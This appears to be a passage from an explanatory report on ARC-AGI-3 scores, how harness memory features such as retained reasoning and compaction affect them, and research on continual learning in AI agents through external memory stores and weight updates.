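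A developer could also train a model on invented games like those in ARC-AGI-3, as the Foundation believes some developers did with the grid puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and argues that official scores should discount it as far as possible. But ARC Prize tests models through the developer's interface, which doesn't reveal what the models were trained on.

If Astra had become much better at learning in general, its scores on other tests should have improved too. Live Science reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. This is only mild evidence against a general improvement, because the index mostly measures skills that developers already train for, and a system could learn new tasks faster without getting better at those.

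The games are also easier to learn from than most real situations. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can rely on an effect after seeing it once, whereas a scientist or a nurse has to repeat an observation many times to separate a real effect from chance. Every game also has a fixed goal that the player can recognize on reaching it. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits and says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

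### One graphics card and nine hours

Astra's score came from one of the most expensive models in the world. ARC Prize's contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, shows what cheaper systems can do. Entrants must use models with openly available weights and run them offline on a single graphics processor. They have nine hours to finish all the hidden games, or about ten minutes a game.

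The contest's first milestone winner scored 1.21%. Banwait reports 16.53% for a later system called Sarbloh. Banwait is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, but Kaggle computed the score on hidden games. Sarbloh scored 59.4% in a single run on the public games, which shows how misleading public scores can be.

Banwait's first attempt, which adapted an existing harness, never scored above 0.27%. The model restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without finishing one. He concluded that it could write good code but couldn't see the board. A language model receives each frame as a sequence of 4,096 numbers, so cells that touch on the screen may be far apart in the text. Sarbloh therefore first runs ordinary code that groups cells into objects, tracks them between frames and works out facts such as which areas connect. It also gives each object a possible purpose,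 marked as a guess, and suggests one action that would test it.

To test the idea, Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of a maze game. With the raw numbers, it failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture of the board, it finished in 12 to 24. With the picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write programs, it needed 6, while people need about 10. He ran each condition only once, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the difference between failing after 200 actions and finishing in 6 is too big to dismiss.

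The *ARC-AGI-3* paper denies that perception holds models back, citing the 97.1% that Opus 4.6 reached on one game through the same numerical interface. But the Duke harness behind that result let the model run Python on the frames, which may have helped it see the board much as Banwait's code did. If so, the scores below 1% in March understated how well models could learn, because testers saw a picture while the models got numbers. Sarbloh's own score still leaves a wide gap, so even with good perception, a small model given little time mostly fails to learn an unfamiliar game.

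### Chollet's position

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people may look back on roughly this model as the moment AGI was created. ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. When ARC Prize released the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Chollet reviewed that statement before ARC Prize published it. His own signed position dates from January 2026, eight months before Astra's results, when no frontier model had made real progress on the games. He and his colleagues wrote that AGI had not arrived, that the reasoning of current systems depends on their knowledge, and that researchers still need ways to separate the two. They considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce revolutionary ideas to be science fiction still.

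In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted a harsher remark of Chollet's, that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention to language models. Chollet said this on a podcast in 2024, before o1 and o3, and it fits poorly with his later praise for chain-of-thought training. Afifi-Sabet also writes that no language model has come close to the mark on Chollet's benchmark, which was no longer true after September.

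Chollet's practical test for AGI is that it will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. After Astra's results, the games no longer count as such tasks, at least at a cost of $342 a game. For its next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people would find those hard too, so a low AI score would not show that tasks easy for people and hard for AI still exist.

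## Memory during a task: keeping notes, reasoning and summaries

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the same weights. The difference was in how much of its own earlier work the model could see when it chose its next move. That is a kind of memory, though more temporary than the kind LeCun asks for.

### What a language model forgets, and when

A language model works in separate calls. In a game, the cycle goes like this:

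1. The harness puts together a text with the instructions, the current board and whatever it has kept from earlier moves.
2. The model processes the text, writes a chain of thought, and gives a reply that names an action.
3. The harness carries out the action and receives the new board.
4. The harness chooses what goes into the next text, and the cycle starts again.

Because the weights stay fixed, the model loses anything the harness leaves out in step 4. Suppose the model presses a key, guesses in its chain of thought that the key moves every block except the blue ones, and plans to test the guess by clicking a blue block. If the harness keeps only the name of the key, the next call starts with a changed board but without the guess or the plan. The model has to interpret the game again, and may interpret it differently.

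These fresh starts are frequent in ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the documentation for its test software, each reply contains one action, so a game of 300 actions takes at least 300 calls.

Resending the history is also expensive. *More Context, More Cost?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a programming agent that makes 20 calls, the first with 10,000 input tokens and each later one with 10,000 more than the one before. The last call contains 200,000 tokens, but the 20 calls together contain 2.1 million. GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). At that price, the input for the 20 calls would cost $16.80. Input that the provider has recently processed and cached costs $0.40 per million tokens. If everything but the new text came from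 the cache, the total would fall to about $2.40, excluding any charge for storing the cached text.

### A longer context window

The simplest remedy is to keep the whole history word for word in the model's context window, which loses nothing until the window is full. Some models now accept a million tokens, but a single game can exceed that. A board has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's models receive roughly one token per cell, so a million tokens hold about 244 boards. ARC Prize published a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game, and keeping 708 boards would take about 2.9 million tokens.

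The model also has to find and use what is in the window. OpenAI tests this with the MRCR benchmark, in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on those of up to a million. Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. If each lookup succeeded at the rate scored on the longest conversations, Sol would get ten in a row right about 5% of the time and Astra about 69%.

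Other companies' models also do well on tests of this kind. GraphWalks fills the window with a list of connections between points, which the model has to follow from a given starting point. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives GraphWalks scores of 99.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 98.7% for Astra, 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 90.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Google chose these figures for its own launch, as OpenAI chose the MRCR figures.

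Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote on the day of Astra's launch that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing problem with long contexts, though he had not yet used the model. But the firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on long-context reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The results don't necessarily conflict, because MRCR tests whether a model can find a passage in the text, whereas reasoning over a long context can mean combining many passages without being told which ones matter.

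Some programmers who use these models daily remain cautious about long histories. Spletzer (2026) reports in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now offers to shorten the history automatically at 400,000 tokens, even though some of its models accept a million. He tries to stay under 200,000. This is one person's habit, not a measurement, but OpenAI also says that a fuller window can slightly impair performance.

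### Notes the model chooses to keep

The model can also write notes for itself, and the harness can include them in every later call. Notes take up little space, and people can read them. In one game, Astra recorded the controls as `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)`, where each entry gives an operation and the coordinates of the cell to click for it. A few such lines can replace dozens of boards.

The drawback of relying on notes is that the model must choose what to record before it knows what will matter. A detail that looked irrelevant on level 1 may be needed on level 5. If the model didn't write it down and the harness has dropped the old boards, the model can recover it only by experimenting again. Notes also tend to record conclusions without the evidence for them, so a guess can look like an established fact 50 moves later.

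Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an attempt to stop invented or weakly supported claims from dominating later decisions. Each note carries a confidence level from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule confirmed repeatedly in the game. But the model assigns the levels, so an overconfident model can still mislead itself.

A harness can keep all the original observations by saving them in a file outside the context window and letting the model search it. But the model will find a useful observation only if it starts a search and uses the right query.

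### Retained reasoning

With retained reasoning, the harness also passes the model the chain of thought behind each earlier action. The next call then contains the guess about the blue blocks, the reason for it and the plan to test it. It also contains the ideas the model has rejected, which notes often leave out, so the model is less likely to try them again.

Retained reasoning takes up room in the context window, and wrong assumptions stay there along with right ones. It also makes a system harder to inspect, because developers generally don't show outsiders the full chain of thought. In OpenAI's case, the harness sends an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI's system restores the associated reasoning. ARC Prize could therefore measure how much retained reasoning and compaction together helped Astra, but couldn't see what the reasoning contained.

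### Compaction

Even a large context window eventually fills up. The crude response is rolling truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages to make room for new ones. It ignores what the messages contain, so it deletes a rule the model learned on the first move as readily as the record of a wasted move.

Compaction replaces the old history with a summary, and the model continues its work with that summary at the start of a nearly empty context window. The summary can keep a rule from the first move and leave out the 40 boards that led to it. But the model loses whatever the summary omits, and in a long task the next compaction summarizes that summary. If each compaction preserved 90% of the details that still matter, five in a row would preserve 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

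OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With Astra, it therefore introduced an experimental feature in Codex, its programming tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next without repeated summarizing. It can also search an outside record of the earlier windows for a requirement or a test result that the notes missed.

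### OpenAI's experiment of July 2026

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's games. In the recorded games, the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress.

They blamed two features of the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of past moves with brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 boards. In a long game, the model could therefore no longer see the introductory level, where a player learns the basic rules.

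OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games with the official harness and with a version that retained reasoning and used compaction. With the second version, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The token savings help explain the gain. Without its earlier reasoning, Sol had to interpret the game again before every move, which took up most of its output. With the reasoning retained, it thought less before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

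One limit of the experiment is that OpenAI ran it on its own model, using games that anyone can study in advance. But the model and the games were the same in both conditions, so familiarity with the games is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. A bigger limit is that OpenAI reported a score only for the two changes together. It says that each one helped, but not by how much. Even with both changes, Sol remained below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

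### Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize repeated the comparison in September with a newer model and the semi-private games, which makes its results stronger evidence. It ran Astra at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it replies. The costs are for all 55 games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
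|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter, a harness that retains reasoning and uses compaction, scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. More thinking before each move only partly made up for the memory lost in the Standard harness. The run at maximum effort was also the cheapest in both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves, and each move requires another call that includes the history.

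Retained reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the last row. At "none" the model should have little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 61 points. Most of that gain presumably came from compaction, or from the adapter keeping the model's full replies where the Standard harness keeps only notes. This is a guess, because ARC Prize published no runs with only one of the adapter's two features. Oddly, "none" did better than "low" in the Standard harness, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in the visible reply, where some of it survives to the next call.

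Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort setting in both harnesses. On these, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer total tokens. The token reduction looks smaller than in OpenAI's experiment because this count includes input tokens and leaves out the games on which the Standard harness failed.

Memory handling doesn't account for most of the progress between the two models. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games without the extra memory, while Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with it. TNW points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness. OpenAI also put those two numbers side by side in its launch table, and stated in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness.

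### Two interpretations of the gap

OpenAI says the Standard harness withholds memory that its models have learned to rely on. It trains them to reason privately before they act, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarizes the conversation when it grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. On this view, a test that discards the reasoning measures a product nobody uses, and the low score reflects the harness more than the model.

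ARC Prize accepts that it is legitimate to use the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. But it wants one minimal interface for all models, which supplies everything needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It believes that "a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under these conditions".

The comparison with people favours OpenAI. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had just been thinking. A person who forgot every thought after each key press and had only brief notes would surely have needed more actions.

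ARC Prize's argument is stronger for judging how general a system is. Someone who knew they would forget everything but their notes could learn to write very good notes. Astra's score in the Standard harness suggests that it writes such notes far better than Sol, and a test that gave every model its preferred memory would hide the difference. Developers also use models in many different harnesses, some of which don't keep the model's reasoning. The Standard score is therefore a reasonable measure of adaptability, while the adapter score is better evidence of whether the system can learn an unfamiliar game.

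Each side also benefits from the choice it recommends. OpenAI gets a much higher score, and it advises developers and testers to use its newer Responses API, which stores the reasoning, instead of its older Chat Completions API. Because only OpenAI can read that reasoning, customers who depend on it will find it harder to move a half-finished task to another company's model. ARC Prize needs comparable scores for its leaderboard, and a benchmark with room for improvement attracts more attention than one with a score of 99.9%. Still, ARC Prize published both scores on the day Astra launched, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both harnesses.

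TNW concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That overstates the difference because, as TNW notes, the adapter uses documented features that any paying developer can switch on. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell harnesses too.

### Perfect scores from other harnesses

Makers of agent software soon claimed similar results without a developer's private memory features. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that keeps its memory in files. The harness logs every board and starts a new conversation with the model, Claude Opus 5, for each round of planning. The model searches the log, writes and runs small programs to test its ideas, and saves a list of actions for the harness to carry out. Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test.

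The 99.95% score should count as unverified. Strands Agents mentions 25 games, the number in the public set, but does not name the set or report any check by ARC Prize. If it used the public games, the comparison with 30.16% would be misleading, because that score comes from the harder semi-private games. Chollet and colleagues reported record scores on the earlier grid puzzles only for hidden sets, to reduce the risk that a system had been fitted to the test.

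A score on public games proves little by itself, because people's insight into the games can produce a very high one. In April 2026, ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into a harness, which scored 95.3% on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Memory tools don't guarantee a good score. OpenClaw, a harness that gave a model memory and tools for running code, scored 5.2% on the same leaderboard in May.

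Strands Agents published its code, so others can repeat the run and look for such insight. It says Nvidia, which reported 100% with the same model, did not publish its code. Even if the 99.95% holds up, it would be a result for Opus 5 together with the log, the search tools and the programs. It would support the view that the model had lacked memory and tools more than the ability to work out the games, but it would not show that Opus 5 alone can do what Astra did.

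### When the task ends

None of these remedies changes the weights. Astra finished nearly every game in the semi-private set with its weights unchanged. Its reasoning, notes and summaries help with the later levels of a game, but a new game begins without them unless someone saves and restores them.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, by the software vendor Agno, reports that a small Gemini Flash model scored 37.33 when it started from nothing and 96.42 when it received manuals that a stronger model had written about the games. These are Agno's own figures. The manuals covered the test games, so the second score doesn't measure how well the small model learns something unfamiliar. The stronger model's knowledge outlasted its task only because Agno saved it as text and gave it to the small model.

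## Memory across tasks: learning from experience after training

The manuals that Agno's stronger model wrote helped the weaker one only because Agno saved them and passed them on. A system capable of continual learning would improve from task to task without such outside help, while keeping its earlier abilities. A customer-service agent that learned on Monday how its bank handles disputed card payments would handle a dispute faster on Tuesday and still know how to replace a lost card.

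Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe this kind of learning with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside the model, and e is new experience, such as a record of the agent's actions and the feedback on them. The agent learns through U, a procedure that turns these into new weights θ′, a new store s′, or both. Most agents in use have fixed weights, so those without a store do not improve with experience.

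### Why new training can erase old abilities

The obvious way to let a model learn from experience is to keep training it as it works. But a network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

A network with two weights can show how learning a new task damages performance on an old one. Let the output be y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. The old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which the network does correctly. The new task is to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The network outputs 1, so training raises w₁ to 3. Training doesn't change w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. The network now does the new task correctly but outputs 4 on the old one. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would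 solve both tasks, but training can find them only if it still includes the old example.

Around 2016 and 2017, researchers developed four main defences. Replay keeps some old examples and mixes them into the new training. Distillation trains the network to go on giving its old answers while it learns new ones. Expansion adds new weights for the new task and freezes the rest. Regularization makes it costly to change weights that mattered earlier, for example by minimizing

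new error + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, only w₁ affects the new answer. Strong protection of w₁ would keep the old task intact and stop the network from learning the new one. This conflict between keeping and learning is known as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

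Forgetting is harder to guard against in a language model because nobody has a full list of its abilities to test after each update. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a paper that favours learning outside the weights, cites earlier studies which found that successive rounds of training eroded a model's domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Even an update that corrects one fact can damage unrelated abilities.

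### Storing experience outside the model

An external store avoids this kind of damage. The simplest kind is a file of notes like those Astra kept during a game, except that the harness carries it over to later tasks. A retrieval memory such as Mem0 automatically extracts facts from each interaction and adds only the most relevant ones to the prompt. A playbook system such as ACE maintains a collection of lessons and revises it after each task.

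In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory systems that keep raw records, those that correct a record and draw a lesson from it, and those that look for general rules across many similar records. They also warn against letting a memory store grow without limit, because old errors in it contaminate later work.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested Spark, a memory service made by their employer, The Memory Company. Their agent worked for a simulated bank. In each task it talked to a customer played by another model, searched about 700 policy documents, and made changes in the bank's database. It succeeded if the database ended up in the correct state. Spark worked like this:

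1. During the conversation, the agent can search the store by describing the customer's situation. The harness reminds it to do so but never inserts a memory by itself.
2. When the conversation ends, the agent learns whether it succeeded. In one version of the experiment, an agent that failed also received the correct sequence of actions.
3. The agent reviews the conversation and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". If it failed and doesn't know the right answer, it may record only what to avoid.
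4. Software checks that the rule includes the exact values on which the decision depends. Spark rejects worthless entries and merges duplicates.
5. Spark saves the rule together with a question that a future agent might ask. An agent that later retrieves the rule reports whether it helped, and this affects how high the rule ranks in future searches.

The agent can't save anything before the conversation ends, which keeps a confident mistake out of the store until the result is known.

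In each condition, the agent attempted 97 tasks four times each. Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without Spark, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had failed all four times without Spark.

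Tablan and colleagues argue that Spark did more than save answers, even though the agent met the same 97 tasks in every round. They point out that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognize the situation. They also swapped the two models' stores of rules. Mistral reached 28.9% using the rules Sonnet had written, and Sonnet reached 31.4% using Mistral's. Since the rules helped a model that had not written them, they must contain more than notes only their writer could use.

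The swap doesn't show that the agent got better at banking in general, and other results suggest that it didn't. All 97 tasks ran once before any ran again. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet Mistral's 9 successes in that round were not significantly different from the 6 it had without Spark. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task tends to depend on its own rule. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent with fixed weights can learn to handle situations that recur, but it provides almost no evidence about unfamiliar ones. Each condition also ran only once, and the feedback was always correct, whereas customers' feedback wouldn't always be.

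### Changing the weights in use

One of several methods that change the weights is test-time training, which ARC contestants used to adapt a network to each puzzle. A system can also adapt to a document it has to read by training to predict each next word. Zhao and colleagues note that test-time training contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful adjustments for later tasks.

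Another approach separates slow weights, which hold the general abilities and rarely change, from a small set of fast weights that absorb new experience. A common way to build the fast part is a low-rank adapter. Suppose one layer of the network has a grid W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, almost 16.8 million numbers. The adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin grids:

W′ = W + AB

If A is 4,096 × 8 and B is 8 × 4,096, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. Training changes only A and B, and deleting them restores the original model exactly. After 100 tasks, however, there may be 100 adapters, and the system has to pick the right one for each new task or merge them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists wrong choices, conflicts between merged adapters and slow drift among the new problems such designs cause.

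A model can also write its own training data. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT proposed a method of this kind in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Suppose the model has to absorb a passage stating that a bank charges no transfer fee during an account's first 30 days:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several texts based on it, such as "A customer who opened an account three weeks ago pays nothing for a transfer."
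2. A training procedure adjusts an adapter so that the model becomes more likely to produce these texts.
3. The adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The score on those questions becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to good answers.

The first step is included because a network trained on a single sentence may learn to repeat it without being able to use it. The varied texts state consequences that the passage only implies. The last step differs from ordinary training on checkable answers because it rewards the model for writing good training material, so over many passages the model learns how to teach itself.

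The method needs questions with known answers while the model is learning to write its training texts, and it needs a short training run for every passage. It also doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger's team made successive updates, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

Weight updates are also hard to manage. If Spark stores a wrong rule, someone can find the entry and delete it, but a wrong lesson that training has spread over thousands of weights has no such entry. Undoing the whole update also removes whatever else the model learned in it. Tablan and colleagues add that every update requires new evaluation and safety checks, since the updated model may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the lesson.

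### Six domains with something to discover

Continual learning is hard to test because a strong model can do well on every task in a series without learning anything from the series. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with tasks whose useful patterns are specific to the test, so the model can't know them from its training text.

| Domain | Series | What a learner can discover |
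|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the important code is and how to run the tests |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | The full set of transmitters, some of them silent in any one scan |
| Epidemiology | 20 reports on five studies of a fictional disease | Which traits predict survival across all the studies |
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the obscure table and column names mean |
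| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years of furniture sales | How growth depends on product and city |

Each system works through the series with access to its earlier experience. It also does the same items with no memory of the others. The benchmark's main measure is the share of the possible improvement that memory achieves:

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

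Here r₁ is the reward with memory, r₀ the reward without it, and r_max the highest possible reward. In the database domain, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, so a correct answer after three queries earns 0.8. A wrong answer earns nothing, and the maximum for 40 questions is 40. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 8.2 without memory and 22.05 with it. Its gain was (22.05 − 8.2) / (40 − 8.2) = 43.6%.

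No system came close to that figure on average over the six domains:

| Kind of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Programming agent with compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad the model edits itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE playbook | not tested | 8.6% |

Keeping the full history gave the highest gain of any system, 25.4%. The notepad did worse with both models. The playbook system achieved 8.6%, less than half of what the same model got from its full history, and cost $62.80 per run compared with $18.40. Asawa and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping the full history. That is true of the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4 at nearly the same cost. The ranking is also somewhat uncertain, because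 the margin of error for GPT-5.4 with its full history was plus or minus 9.1 points.

Keeping the full history probably worked well because, as in the games, a note-taker has to choose what to record before knowing what will matter. But keeping everything was possible only because the series were short, so the benchmark can't show which method would be best for an agent that works for a year.

A high gain doesn't always mean good performance, because a system that starts badly has more room to improve. In the epidemiology domain, a report scores zero if it is no better than assigning the average survival rate to every group of patients. Sonnet's total rose from −1.58 without memory to −0.78 with a notepad. The maximum was 3.24, so the formula gives a gain of 16.5%, even though the system still did worse than assigning the average.

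Memory can also hurt performance. In the poker domain, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated each hand as new, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponents followed fixed rules, which should have made them easy to learn. Full history helped Sonnet slightly in poker but reduced the winnings of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### When the database changes

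Halfway through the database questions, the benchmark changes the database. It adds a column of updated prices but keeps the old one. It splits the dates in one table into separate columns for year and month and erases 30% of the original dates. It also renames a table to mark it as out of date and deletes some of its rows.

Several of these changes don't produce an error message. An agent that remembers where the prices are can run the same query as before, get a plausible but outdated number, and learn of the mistake only from feedback that its answer was wrong. Asawa and colleagues report that frontier systems often held on to incorrect early beliefs even after such feedback. They don't say how often this happened, so it's unclear how much it lowered the scores.

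A likely cause is that the old belief has more support in the record. By question 21, an agent may have seen the old price column give correct answers many times and fail once. Searching a memory store has a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues point out that an outdated fact can still closely match a query's meaning, so a search based on meaning will keep finding it. Recording when each fact last proved correct would help, but only if the model uses the date.

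Making agents quicker to abandon old beliefs would cause other failures. In the sales domain, one agent received a score of 0.945 out of 1 and concluded that it had predicted too many sales in New York. It changed its forecast for king-size bed frames to about 228 a year for five years. The next score was 0.936, and the agent concluded that it had now predicted too few sales. Its new forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years. The agent treated a tiny difference between two high scores as a reason to discard its knowledge of long-term growth.

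In the epidemiology domain, an agent failed to apply useful information that was already in its notes, so a better memory store wouldn't have helped. Because each study recorded different traits, the agent had to use earlier studies to estimate survival for some groups of patients. By the 15th report, it had seen data on family history, memory tests and a relevant protein. But it treated the 28 groups defined by such traits as belonging to another study and gave them all the same estimate.

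### Five assignments in a row

The Continual Learning Exam, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, uses longer pieces of professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments from a particular job. In one task, a team has built a chip around an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent must find out which later bug fixes affect the chip, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, check its security, and write a notice for customers about the remaining faults. Later assignments use results from earlier ones. An agent must pass each assignment to receive the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

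Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of harness and model. The models' weights were fixed, but the harnesses could carry memories from one task to the next. In one run, agents had a single attempt at each assignment. In another, agents that failed were told which category of requirements they had missed and could revise once. Feedback and revision raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, went from 42.2% to 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

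The 47.7% figure understates how well the system did. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 assignments it reached, or 76%. At that rate, an agent would pass five assignments in a row only about 25% of the time (0.76⁵).

The marking is also strict, because the agent must meet every requirement of an assignment, and there are 27 on average. An agent that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of assignments with 27 requirements. The marker is also an AI agent, and it agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its mistakes were independent and always counted against the agent, it would wrongly fail a perfect submission more than half the time. Its mistakes probably go both ways and cluster on a few unclear requirements, so the real effect should be smaller, but the marks for whole assignments are still less reliable than those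 for single requirements.

The 5.3 points don't measure learning across tasks, because an agent with no memory of earlier tasks could also benefit from knowing what it got wrong and trying again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require a matched run in which the harness forgets everything before each task. Asawa and colleagues made that kind of comparison, so their smaller benchmark is better evidence about learning, while the Exam better shows how reliably agents can carry out connected professional work.

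The harness made a large difference on the Exam. With feedback, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Memory may account for part of the difference, but the two harnesses differ in other ways too. Newer models didn't always do better. In Hermes-Agent with feedback, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5%, version 3.7 passed 33.7% and version 3.8 passed 30.7%. Neither benchmark's published results include GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether its skill at taking notes within a game would help it across a series of tasks.

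### Do the weights need to change?

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that an agent can learn continually without updating the model. On this view, the external store learns by taking in feedback, resolving contradictions and improving its own methods of saving and searching, while the model's general abilities stay intact. People can also read the store, correct it, and see where an entry came from. Its size doesn't depend on the size of the model, and the swap between Mistral and Sonnet suggests that it can keep much of its value when a company changes models.

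The main argument for changing weights is that an agent has to find a stored rule before it can use it. As a store fills up, an old entry can rank so low in the search results that the agent never sees it again, which amounts to forgetting. Knowledge in the weights needs no search, and it may apply to situations that no stored rule describes. The epidemiology agent also shows that a model can have a lesson in its notes and still fail to recognize when to use it.

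Some abilities may also be impossible to write down as advice. Reinforcement learning changed the weights of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and improved its contest mathematics more than a page of tips probably could. But that training took place before anyone used the model, on a huge number of problems with known answers. An agent at work sees far fewer examples, and much of its feedback is late or wrong. R1-Zero's results therefore don't show that ordinary use provides enough material to update a model's weights safely.

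An external store looks like the better choice for facts and procedures specific to a workplace. They change often, someone may need to delete them, and the banking study shows that a model can follow them once it finds them. This approach fits Marcus's demand for up-to-date records of particular things, though LeCun would still call it a stopgap. The case for weight updates is stronger for skills that an agent uses constantly and that have proved correct over a long time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests combining the two methods this way, but notes that designers haven't settled when a lesson should move from the store into the weights, or which to follow if the two conflict.

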